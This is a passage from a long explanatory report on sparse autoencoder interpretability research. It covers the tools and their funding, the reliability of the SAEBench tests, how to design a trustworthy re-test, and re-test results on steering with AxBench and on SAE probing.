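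iSAE, an earlier method that also aims for consistency, is closer to what the team asked for. It costs about the same as a TopK SAE and was noticeably more consistent on CLIP. Its single latents made poor classifiers on the vision models but were as good as the others on the language models.

Choi and colleagues don't claim that their gains extend to models with billions of parameters, the ones safety researchers mostly care about. They measured reconstruction, wasted latents, consistency and classification, but not absorption. ConSDL still rewards sparse descriptions, so the incentive in the dog example remains. A reasonable next step for a group with little money would be to run iSAE and ConSDL on one layer of a mid-sized language model and measure both absorption and consistency.

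### New labels for old latents

A newer method can also improve an old SAE without retraining. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation vector in ordinary English, and a second model tries to recover the vector from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports giving the verbalizer the direction of an SAE latent instead of a real activation, to see what would happen. The verbalizer sometimes produced a reasonable label that matched the texts that most activated the latent.

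They had no theory of why this works and called their own test "super unscientific", but the method could still be useful. Labeling latents with a frontier model is expensive, and the result depends on the wording of the prompt and the choice of texts. The verbalizer is cheaper to run and needs only the vector. It also makes different kinds of mistakes, so a disagreement between its label and the frontier model's could be a sign that one of them is wrong.

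Lin and Chanin also tried to score existing labels with NLAs. Their most direct method turned the label into a vector and compared it with the latent's direction, but the scores were almost always very bad, probably because of some conceptual error. Having the verbalizer describe the latent and comparing the description's meaning with the label's worked better. Using only the description's last paragraph, which they call extremely hacky, helped a little more because these particular NLAs put the information about the token itself there. Comparing texts can still give a label a good score when the label and the description are both wrong about when the latent is active.

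According to the post, a formal write-up with proper experiments is needed, and Francesco Zaffino was working on a notebook to improve the NLA labels and compare them with Neuronpedia's. A simple test would be enough. Researchers could take a random sample of latents, label each with both methods, and have a language model use the labels to predict activations on new texts, as in the usual interpretability score. They would also have to count the labels that sound plausible but are made up, because NLAs are known to confabulate.

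Such a test would be particularly useful for Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, the main artifact in the worked entry, because its original labels are hard to obtain. Neuronpedia hosts an NLA for the same model, but judging by its name, it reads layer 53, while the SAE reads layer 50, so somebody would have to check whether the three-layer gap affects the results.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it

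Most of this work depends on Decode Research, the small organization behind Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Johnny Lin as the site's primary contributor and Ashgro Inc as its fiscal sponsor (an established organization that handles a project's money). When Neuronpedia turned to serving SAE researchers in 2024, it described Lin as working full-time on engineering and design, with Joseph Bloom helping on strategy. Curt Tigges later joined them and then left.

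Volunteers help too. In July 2026, Neuronpedia reported a surge of contributions to SAELens and thanked four community members, along with Chanin, who was keeping up with fixes and updates. Others train SAEs for newer models. In their May post, Lin and Chanin list additions for eight models, including four Qwen 3 models by Adam Karvonen and Olmo 3 32B by Bartosz Cywiński. Each addition covers only a single middle layer. That is far less than Gemma Scope offers, but it may well be enough for someone who wants to search a dataset.

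Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, now do some of the work. Lin and Chanin say they use AI "all the time" for coding, though they don't say how much of SAELens or Neuronpedia it writes. They ask volunteers not to paste a task into Claude or Codex and submit whatever comes out. An agent can produce a contribution in minutes, but one of the very few maintainers still has to read it. Agents probably help most with jobs that have a clear right answer, such as writing a loader for an SAE whose publisher has supplied test values.

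The money comes mainly from small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has funded several interpretability projects and gave Neuronpedia a year of early funding. Clarke and colleagues wrote around 2024 that projects associated with Bloom had received over $500,000 through Decode Research and Neuronpedia. A search found neither the size of the LTFF grant nor Decode Research's current budget.

Some individual grants are public. According to Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026), a copy of an entry in the LTFF's grants database, Bryce Meyer received $90,000. Other grants went through Manifund, a website where donors give trusted people a budget to distribute. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* lists what Nanda has funded in this way:

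| Purpose | Amount | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| A year as main maintainer of TransformerLens, including large changes to the code | $90,000 | LTFF |
| Four to six months of independent research on improving SAEs | $55,000 | Nanda, through Manifund |
| Bridge funding for TransformerLens | $13,000 | Nanda, through Manifund |
| SAELens and other Decode Research projects | $6,800 | Nanda, through Manifund |

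Nanda leads the team that cut back on SAE research, so he evidently thought the tools were still worth supporting.

Clarke and colleagues proposed a small study of whether some latents make more sense in groups than individually, the sort of question about limitations that the DeepMind team later recommended. They asked for between $6,400 and $18,800 to pay two researchers for one to two months, with only $400 for computing in the cheapest version. In contrast, Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* describes a grant purely for computing, to produce 40 million pages of activation records and labels for the large Gemma Scope suite, but doesn't show the amount.

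Ordinary donations don't seem to contribute much. The donation page for Neuronpedia and SAELens, *Decode*, lists only one donor, and it is Chanin.

Chanin's name comes up often because so few people do this work. He develops SAELens, helps write Neuronpedia's newsletter, trained the SAEs for the early NLA experiments, and led the study of absorption. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, Nanda wrote that Tigges had been the main person at Decode Research with a research background. Nanda was sad to see Tigges go and had asked Chanin to apply for the grant. Chanin worked out well as a replacement, but finding him depended on one funder knowing whom to ask.

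The overlap affects the evidence too. Lin, Tigges, Bloom, Chanin and Nanda all worked on SAEBench, the collection of tests for SAEs, according to the author list in ML Anthology's *Chanin, David*. The people who maintain and fund the tools therefore helped design one of the main ways of judging them. They are probably the best qualified to do so, and they have published plenty of results unfavorable to SAEs, but a funder with $10,000 to spend might get more from a study by someone outside this group than from another by someone in it.

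Money for maintenance is probably better spent on people already involved. Paying a second person to handle some SAELens releases while Chanin is still there would make any later handover easier. Clarke and colleagues budgeted $3,000 per person per month. At that rate, a quarter-time position would cost about $9,000 a year, although an experienced engineer would probably expect considerably more.

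## How should a re-test be designed so that its result can be trusted?

The simplest rule is to re-test a method on a schedule, say once a year. Nobody has to watch for changes, but if nothing relevant has changed, somebody spends weeks confirming an old result. The alternative is to wait for an event that could change the result, such as a new model family, a new way of training SAEs, a stronger baseline or a fix to a known flaw. That only works if somebody is watching for such events. A reasonable compromise is to review the record once a year and re-test only the methods whose results such an event could change.

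How much of the test needs repeating depends on what prompted the re-test. If a better language model might replace an SAE for searching datasets, it's enough to run the new model on the same data, because the SAE's old results still stand. If there is a new method for training SAEs, only the SAE needs a new run. A new model family changes both sides of the comparison, so both need to be run again.

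The DeepMind team set a looser condition for returning to SAE research, which was either an important and tractable new direction or significant progress on the core problems. That is sensible for a research group, since no single number could cover every good reason to change course. But outsiders can't tell whether anyone has met the condition, and a busy team could easily go years without considering it.

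The March experiment could provide a measurable trigger for a re-test. On unfamiliar prompts, linear probes scored 0.039 lower when the team trained them on a fine-tuned SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The entry might include an instruction to repeat the full experiment once a published SAE reduces this gap to below 0.02. Checking that takes one SAE, one probe and the old dataset. The 0.02 threshold is arbitrary, but people can at least agree on whether an SAE has met it.

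### What SAEBench measures

Most re-tests of SAEs will probably use SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, at some stage. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven types, so a new SAE can be compared with many others. The aim was to stop judging SAEs mainly by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

Reconstruction is still one of the eight tests. Its score is the share of the model's predictive ability that survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations:

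$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction error, $H^*$ is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is its error when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Automated interpretability tests how well a latent's label predicts its activity.

Two tests check whether single latents match concepts. Sparse probing picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, and trains a linear probe on only those latents. The absorption test checks for feature absorption in latents for first letters, such as "starts with S".

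The other four tests involve changing latents. In RAVEL, researchers copy some of the latents for "Tokyo" into the activations for "Paris". Ideally, the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there, and the score averages success on both. The unlearning test suppresses latents that are active on biology texts and checks whether the model gets worse at questions about dangerous biology while remaining good at other subjects.

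Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is SAEBench's version of SHIFT, without human judgment of the latents. It sets the $N$ latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the biased probe's lost accuracy returns. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a separate probe for each of several professions, removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more that probe's accuracy falls than the others'.

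Karvonen and colleagues warn against combining the scores into one number, because users want different things from an SAE and some tests are noisier than others. They also recommend testing SAEs at several sparsity levels alongside directly comparable baselines. Many scores depend heavily on how many latents are active, so a gain at one level may have little to do with the new method.

SAEBench later gained a second probing test, sae-probes, based on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the first test, and selects the probe's settings by cross-validation (trying them on held-out parts of the training data).

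### The audit of May 2026

Benchmarks can be faulty. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of these tests in three ways. Chanin isn't a neutral party, because he maintains SAELens, co-wrote SAEBench, and helped create the synthetic data used in the audit. He also left out the absorption test, which he had helped write, because he says it diagnoses one flaw and doesn't measure overall quality. But he published his code, and his main finding is unflattering to a benchmark he co-wrote.

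He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. He changed only the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as which examples it samples), so any variation in the scores was noise. On sae-probes with five latents, accuracy averaged 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002. On TPP with ten latents, the usual setting, the score averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so two runs on the same SAE could easily differ by half the average score.

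A test can also be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations made from 16,384 known directions. He ranked the SAEs by how closely their latents matched the true directions, then compared this ranking with the one from each test. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

For sparse probing, the correlation between an SAE's quality and its score was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. For TPP at its usual setting, it was about zero. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to get lower scores at 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE directly from the true features, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR, even with ten latents.

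This check can't cover RAVEL or automated interpretability, because they need real language and the check uses synthetic data. The sparse-probing result applies to the general procedure, not to the 113 datasets in sae-probes.

In the last check, Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at up to 28 points during training. With 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. With ten latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. The synthetic results are probably stronger evidence than these declines. Longer training might really make an SAE worse at separating concepts, since the sparsity penalty encourages absorption, but that wouldn't explain why a perfect SAE loses on SCR.

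Chanin concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP to judge SAEs, and that sae-probes is the most reliable of the six tests he audited. He divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the fluctuation in each SAE's score from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 1.8 for automated interpretability and 14.2 for reconstruction error. So even the best of the audited tests distinguishes the SAEs much less clearly than reconstruction error, the measure SAEBench was supposed to improve on.

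The audit also weakens older evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that they did best on five of the eight tests, including SCR and TPP. That leaves absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, which is still a fair amount of evidence but less than there seemed to be in 2025.

### The minimum reliable difference

Suppose a researcher runs a test once on each of two SAEs and the scores differ by $\Delta$. If scores from repeated runs on one SAE have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then for two equally good SAEs $\Delta$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, because both scores contribute noise. If the researcher knew $\sigma$ exactly, 95% of these chance differences would be smaller in magnitude than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$.

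In practice the researcher has only an estimate, $s$, and an estimate from five runs can easily be too low. The t distribution allows for this. With five runs there are four degrees of freedom, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.776:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

This is the minimum reliable difference for two single runs. Chanin reports the following values for the 65,000-latent SAE:

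| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

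Suppose a new SAE scores 0.03 higher than an old one. On sae-probes with five latents, the difference is very unlikely to be noise, because it is nearly four times the threshold of 0.008. On SCR with 500 latents, where the threshold is 0.086, the same difference is almost no evidence that the new SAE is better.

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each, and $s$ estimated from those runs, it becomes

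$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

This threshold is about $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five. Chanin gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, but these don't follow from his formula and would make people overconfident. Six runs of each SAE would lower the SCR threshold to about 0.028, just low enough to detect a gain of 0.03. But this would show only that the new SAE has a higher SCR score, and with 500 latents a higher score may well be a bad sign.

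The thresholds in the table are only a rough guide for other SAEs. The standard deviation for SCR with 500 latents was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 Small, so anyone running a re-test should measure the noise on their own SAE. This isn't very expensive. Chanin ran the tests five times on each of four SAEs, which took about 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor and $30 in fees for the language model that writes and checks the labels.

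The threshold also applies to a single comparison, but the audit tracked 34 scores, so even if two SAEs were equally good on all of them, one or two scores would on average differ by more than their thresholds. If the true gain equals the threshold, a single pair of runs will miss it about half the time, so a small observed gap doesn't prove that two SAEs are equally good.

### Training seeds

The noise described so far comes from testing the same SAE repeatedly. Testing whether a new training method is better adds a second source of noise, because SAEs trained from different seeds differ from one another.

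Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds for each version. He then divided the variation in each score into the part due to the version, the part due to the training seed, and the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next:

| Test | Version | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 25% | 9% | 66% |
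| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Only seven of the 34 scores had a version share clearly above chance, and four of those were basic reconstruction measures. For nine scores, a different version scored best with each seed. As Chanin notes, this would happen fairly often by luck with four versions and three seeds, so it illustrates the problem more than it adds evidence for it.

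A gap of 0.03 on sae-probes is therefore enough to decide which of two SAEs to download, but not to claim that one training method beats another. That claim requires several SAEs from each method, probably at least three, with $s$ calculated from the differences among SAEs trained in the same way. Each SAE in this experiment took about three hours to train on one H100, so training several is practical at this scale, but it would be a serious burden for a suite like Gemma Scope.

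### Controls with random parts

Guessing, which scores 0.5, may be the wrong baseline for a score of 0.88 on a two-way classification task, because an SAE has tens of thousands of latents and some of them will match almost any concept by luck. Chanin therefore broke a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents in two ways and tested each version. In one, he shuffled the decoder's directions so that each latent had the wrong one. In the other, he replaced the weights with random numbers and set the threshold so that about as many latents were active as before.

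| SAE | sae-probes | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Training the SAE therefore raised its sae-probes score by about 0.14, whereas a comparison with guessing would suggest 0.38. Shuffling the decoder did not affect two of the tests because they use only the encoder. A maintainer who relied on sae-probes alone could unknowingly publish an SAE that was useless for steering. SCR and TPP did detect the shuffled decoder, so they can be used to distinguish a broken SAE from a working one, even though they rank working ones poorly.

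In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and fixed, and the encoder learns to use them. In the frozen-encoder version, fixed random weights determine what each latent responds to, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen version lets the decoder directions move during training but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, where 1 would mean no change.

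They trained all of these on 500 million tokens, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 latents active at a time. "Editing" is the RAVEL test.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
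| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The abstract reports that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, but no single baseline does so on both tasks. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is clearly behind on probing with five latents.

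The researchers' own significance tests support the same conclusion. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Because the tests used only three seeds, the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a new direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 gives the latents a lot of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31 to the new direction. The editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, which weakens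 the objection but doesn't remove it.

The frozen encoder is the most informative control for probing, because a sparse probe uses only the encoder's output and the other two versions can train their encoders freely. It scored 0.638 with one latent, 0.083 below the trained SAE but well above guessing. This agrees with Chanin's random control, which also showed that training helps, but by much less than one would infer from the raw score.

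Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. All three would have passed a re-test that used good reconstruction as the criterion for success.

A brief search found no direct reply to this paper, though one may exist. The researchers call it a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. An earlier exchange concerned the related result that SAEs find seemingly interpretable latents even in language models with random weights. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen, Marks and others accepted that result but thought the automated labeling method partly explained it. That explanation doesn't apply to the probing and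 editing scores here, which involve no labels.

Random controls are useful for other measurements too. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between SAEs trained from different seeds with the similarity between random sets of directions. In some experiments with limited compute, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level.

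### A protocol

A re-test should first repeat the old test unchanged, with the same model, data, SAE and baseline. For the March experiment, that means Gemma 2 9B IT at layer 20, the original prompts, and a dense probe that should again score about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. If it doesn't, something in the code or data has changed, and any new result would be hard to interpret. Chanin did this before his audit and came within 0.012 of the published SAEBench scores on every test except SCR with 500 latents, where his score was 0.042 lower. He also had to patch a crash in RAVEL under a recent version of Transformers.

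While the old setup is working, it's worth running it five times with different seeds to estimate $s$. The SAEBench thresholds don't apply to the March experiment because it uses different data and a different score.

The re-test should then change one thing at a time. A new type of SAE should first be compared with the old baseline on the old model and data. If the SAE, the model and the prompts all change together and the SAE beats the baseline, nobody will know which change was responsible, or whether the result applies to the use in the record. A new model is a partial exception because it needs its own SAE. The baseline then has to be rerun on the new model.

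The March experiment also needs one change to the data, because SAEs could not have outperformed the dense probe on the original prompts. A useful re-test would add harder prompts on which the dense probe makes a fair number of mistakes, and would choose them before anyone looks at the SAE's results on them.

The baselines should be the best methods a user could choose today. For flagging harmful prompts, these include a dense probe and a current language model asked whether a prompt is harmful. The baselines should be tuned as much as the SAE. If the researchers try six ways of training the SAE and only one way of training the probe, they will unintentionally favor the SAE. An SAE with random weights and the same sparsity is easy to add as a control because it needs no training. An SAE trained with its encoder or decoder frozen is a stronger control, but Korznikov and colleagues needed about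 12 hours on an A100 graphics processor to train each model.

Before the first new run, the researchers should publish a dated statement of what will count as success. When Chanin compared the similar Matryoshka SAEs, the tests' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.08, so anyone who chooses the test afterwards can find one that favors almost any SAE. For the March experiment, the statement might read: "On the harder prompts, probes on twenty latents, averaged over three SAEs trained from different seeds, beat the dense probe by more than the minimum reliable difference." It should also say what will count as failure, and any result between the two leaves the entry unchanged.

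The researchers should publish the result whether or not the method beats the baseline. Suppose forty groups each tested an SAE that was really no better than the baseline. On average, one group would find that the SAE won by more than the threshold, and if only that group published, the published evidence would support a use that doesn't work. A failed re-test belongs in the entry for that use, with the date, the software versions and the score from every run.

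## What have re-tests found so far?

Since early 2025, re-tests have made SAEs look better at steering and worse at probing. Some researchers have also gone back to individual neurons, which SAEs had replaced as the main unit of study, and found them more useful than their reputation suggested.

### AxBench and its scoring

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of making a model bring up a given concept, whatever the user asks. They tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for each layer they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automated labels for Gemma Scope latents. To steer with an SAE, they multiplied the labeled latent's direction by a strength and added it to the activations. The model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to measure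 the result.

A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring on Gemma 2 9B. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. Its answer got ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0, while an ordinary average would have given it 1. This harsh rule is justified because almost any method can insert a concept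 if it's allowed to ruin the answer.

The table averages the two layers for each model and shows six of the twelve methods.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a few added weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting and steering | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means: average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.24 | 0.24 |
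| SAE latent | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

SAEs did much worse than prompting and fine-tuning at producing concepts. They did better than the linear probe, which was one of the best methods in AxBench at detecting concepts. This suggests that a direction that detects a concept well may still be poor at producing it.

Bad labels could explain part of the SAEs' result. If a latent is labeled "bridges" but responds to the word "span", steering will produce "span" and the judge will give it no credit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor scores at least partly reflect the automated labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

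To correct for poor latent selection, AxBench also used labeled examples to choose the best latent for each concept. This raised the average AUROC in the detection test from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as a classifier that only counts words (0.914). But the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. So in early 2025 it looked as though better selection would not fix steering.

### Steering with labels from people

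Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts. They used eleven forums, including cooking, law and physics. For every post, they recorded the share of tokens on which each latent was active. A latent then "predicts" a tag if that share exceeds a threshold, and they scored each pairing of a latent with a tag by a modified F1 score:

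$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ counts the posts where the latent correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss.

This changes which latents score highest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". One latent finds 90 of them with 30 false alarms, and another finds 60 with 5 false alarms. The first latent has the higher ordinary F1 score, where $w$ is 1, by 0.82 to 0.73, but the second has the higher modified score, by 0.57 to 0.37. Such a heavy penalty on false alarms seems odd, because users often leave out tags for topics they mention only in passing. Jørgensen and Hansen justify it by saying that it favors a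 high threshold, which picks out the posts that are mainly about the topic.

They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs. For each pair, they fixed the latent at one of 20 strengths while Gemma 2 9B answered 20 instructions, and used cross-validation to choose the strength.

Labels from several of the forums gave scores on a par with AxBench's LoRA reference. Jørgensen and Hansen plot their scores but don't tabulate them, so AxBench's reference values are used here to indicate roughly how large the improvement is. On Gemma 2 9B, LoRA scored 0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31, while SAEs scored 0.191 and 0.140. Prompting still did better, mostly because of fluency and instruction following. The SAEs nearly matched it on the concept rating.

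The experiment takes less than 24 hours on one H100 node for most forums, and for some it fits on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Nobody had to train a new sparse autoencoder, since the weights came from Gemma Scope.

### Is it a fair comparison?

Quite a lot changed between the two experiments:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Automated labels of Gemma Scope latents | Tags that users gave their posts |
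| Choice of latent | The one whose label supplied the concept | The ones that best matched any tag |
| Steering | Adds the latent's direction | Fixes the latent at a set value |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| LoRA score | Measured on AxBench's concepts | Copied from AxBench |

Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used the same strength for every latent, whereas they chose one for each. But in the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this difference probably explains less of the improvement than Jørgensen and Hansen imply.

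A control supports the claim that labels and selection made most of the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents under their old Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as badly as in AxBench. If the new steering procedure were responsible, the random latents should have improved too. In another comparison, they kept the old labels for everything and found that the latents their pipeline had selected still steered better than random ones. So part of the gain comes from picking latents that steer well, and would remain even with the old labels. (The random latents came from less sparse SAEs, but sparsity made little difference when they tested it.)

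The comparison with LoRA is much weaker because it uses SAE scores on the Stack Exchange tags but LoRA scores on AxBench's concepts, which appear to be harder. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a typical automated label. LoRA might have improved too, but nobody trained it on the tags.

The two experiments also test different things. AxBench fixes the concept first, then tests whether the SAE can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline searches a whole forum for the 50 pairs where a latent and a tag match best, so it chooses the concepts along with the latents. Its results are good evidence that some latents steer well, but they provide little evidence about the chance of finding one for a concept that a user has already picked. A fairer test would fix the list of tags in advance, train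 LoRA and ReFT-r1 on the same posts, and count every tag without a usable latent as a failure.

The result may not carry over to other models either. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the pipeline on Llama 3.1 8B with another group's SAEs and couldn't steer it well. On Gemma, they tuned the settings by hand on layer 32 and seven of the forums, but not on layer 17, so the layer 17 results are the better test of the method.

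The language model used as a judge also made some strange decisions. With a latent for cavalry turned up, the steered model changed "The chicken is ready to eat" into a sentence about a horse, but the judge rated the concept as absent. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, although the trial showed no clear bias for or against any method.

Another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B had somewhat more success, though with only one concept. It was an attempt to reproduce a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic steered Claude into an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, this time using the Eiffel Tower. Steering a single latent scored 0.44 over 400 instructions, while prompting scored 1.67. The latent's average ratings for concept, instruction and fluency were 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78. The overall score is lower than all three because the harmonic mean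 is taken for each answer separately, so a zero on any rating gives that answer a score of zero. The best steering strength was about half the usual size of the layer's activations, and the useful range was narrow. Fixing the latent's value worked better than adding its direction, but steering eight latents together hardly helped.

Prompting is still the better way to get a model to talk about a topic. Jørgensen and Hansen hardly dispute this, and describe steering as controlled damage to the model. They see more value in using steering to check labels. If turning up a latent labeled "dinosaur" makes the model suggest dinosaur-themed names for a channel about graduate school applications, the label is probably right about what the latent does. This check is useful to anyone exploring a model with SAEs, even if steering doesn't beat prompting.

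### Why the probing result became more negative

Kantamneni and colleagues re-tested their own work on SAE probing. They had published an early post a few months before the full study, and in the follow-up, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe the new results as "substantially more negative". They say they had badly wanted SAEs to win.

They tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already has ordinary classifiers. On each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the raw activations, chose the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes, which read 16 or 128 latents, added to the candidates. Any improvement in the test score is the SAE's contribution.

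Kantamneni and colleagues at first saw SAEs win on some very noisy datasets, but they had picked the winner by its test score, which nobody would know when choosing a method. Suppose two methods are equally good and each test score has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The higher score will on average be $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$, above the true value. With $\sigma = 0.02$, adding a method with no advantage would seem to raise the score by 0.011. When Kantamneni and colleagues chose by validation score instead, they could no longer reliably tell which method would do better, and the SAEs' advantage vanished.

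They also tested the probes in four harder conditions that should have favored a probe limited to a few meaningful latents: as few as two training examples, one class much rarer than the other, up to half the examples mislabeled, and test data of a different kind from the training data. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions, and newer types of SAE were at best marginally better than older ones.

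Another apparent advantage of SAEs shrank when the baseline improved. Most of the probes used only the activations at the last token of a text. When the researchers let the SAE probe use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, its win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. Against a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the SAE probe's win rate fell to 8.7%. SAE probes do still win sometimes, but a user has no dependable way of knowing when.

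One commenter objected that the study used the same layer for every task, the one where ordinary classifiers did best on average. If the model represents a concept clearly at some other layer, this choice will hurt a sparse probe more than a dense one, which can combine many weakly related signals. Another commenter doubted that this would matter much but accepted that it favored the baselines somewhat. The study didn't test this, but doing so should be fairly easy because Gemma Scope already covers other layers. The test would use validation data to choose a layer for each method.

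The commenter also suspected that even a perfect SAE might lose, and Smith and colleagues raised the same possibility about harmful intent. For example, the model may have no single direction for one of the tasks, deciding whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first.

### The return of the neuron

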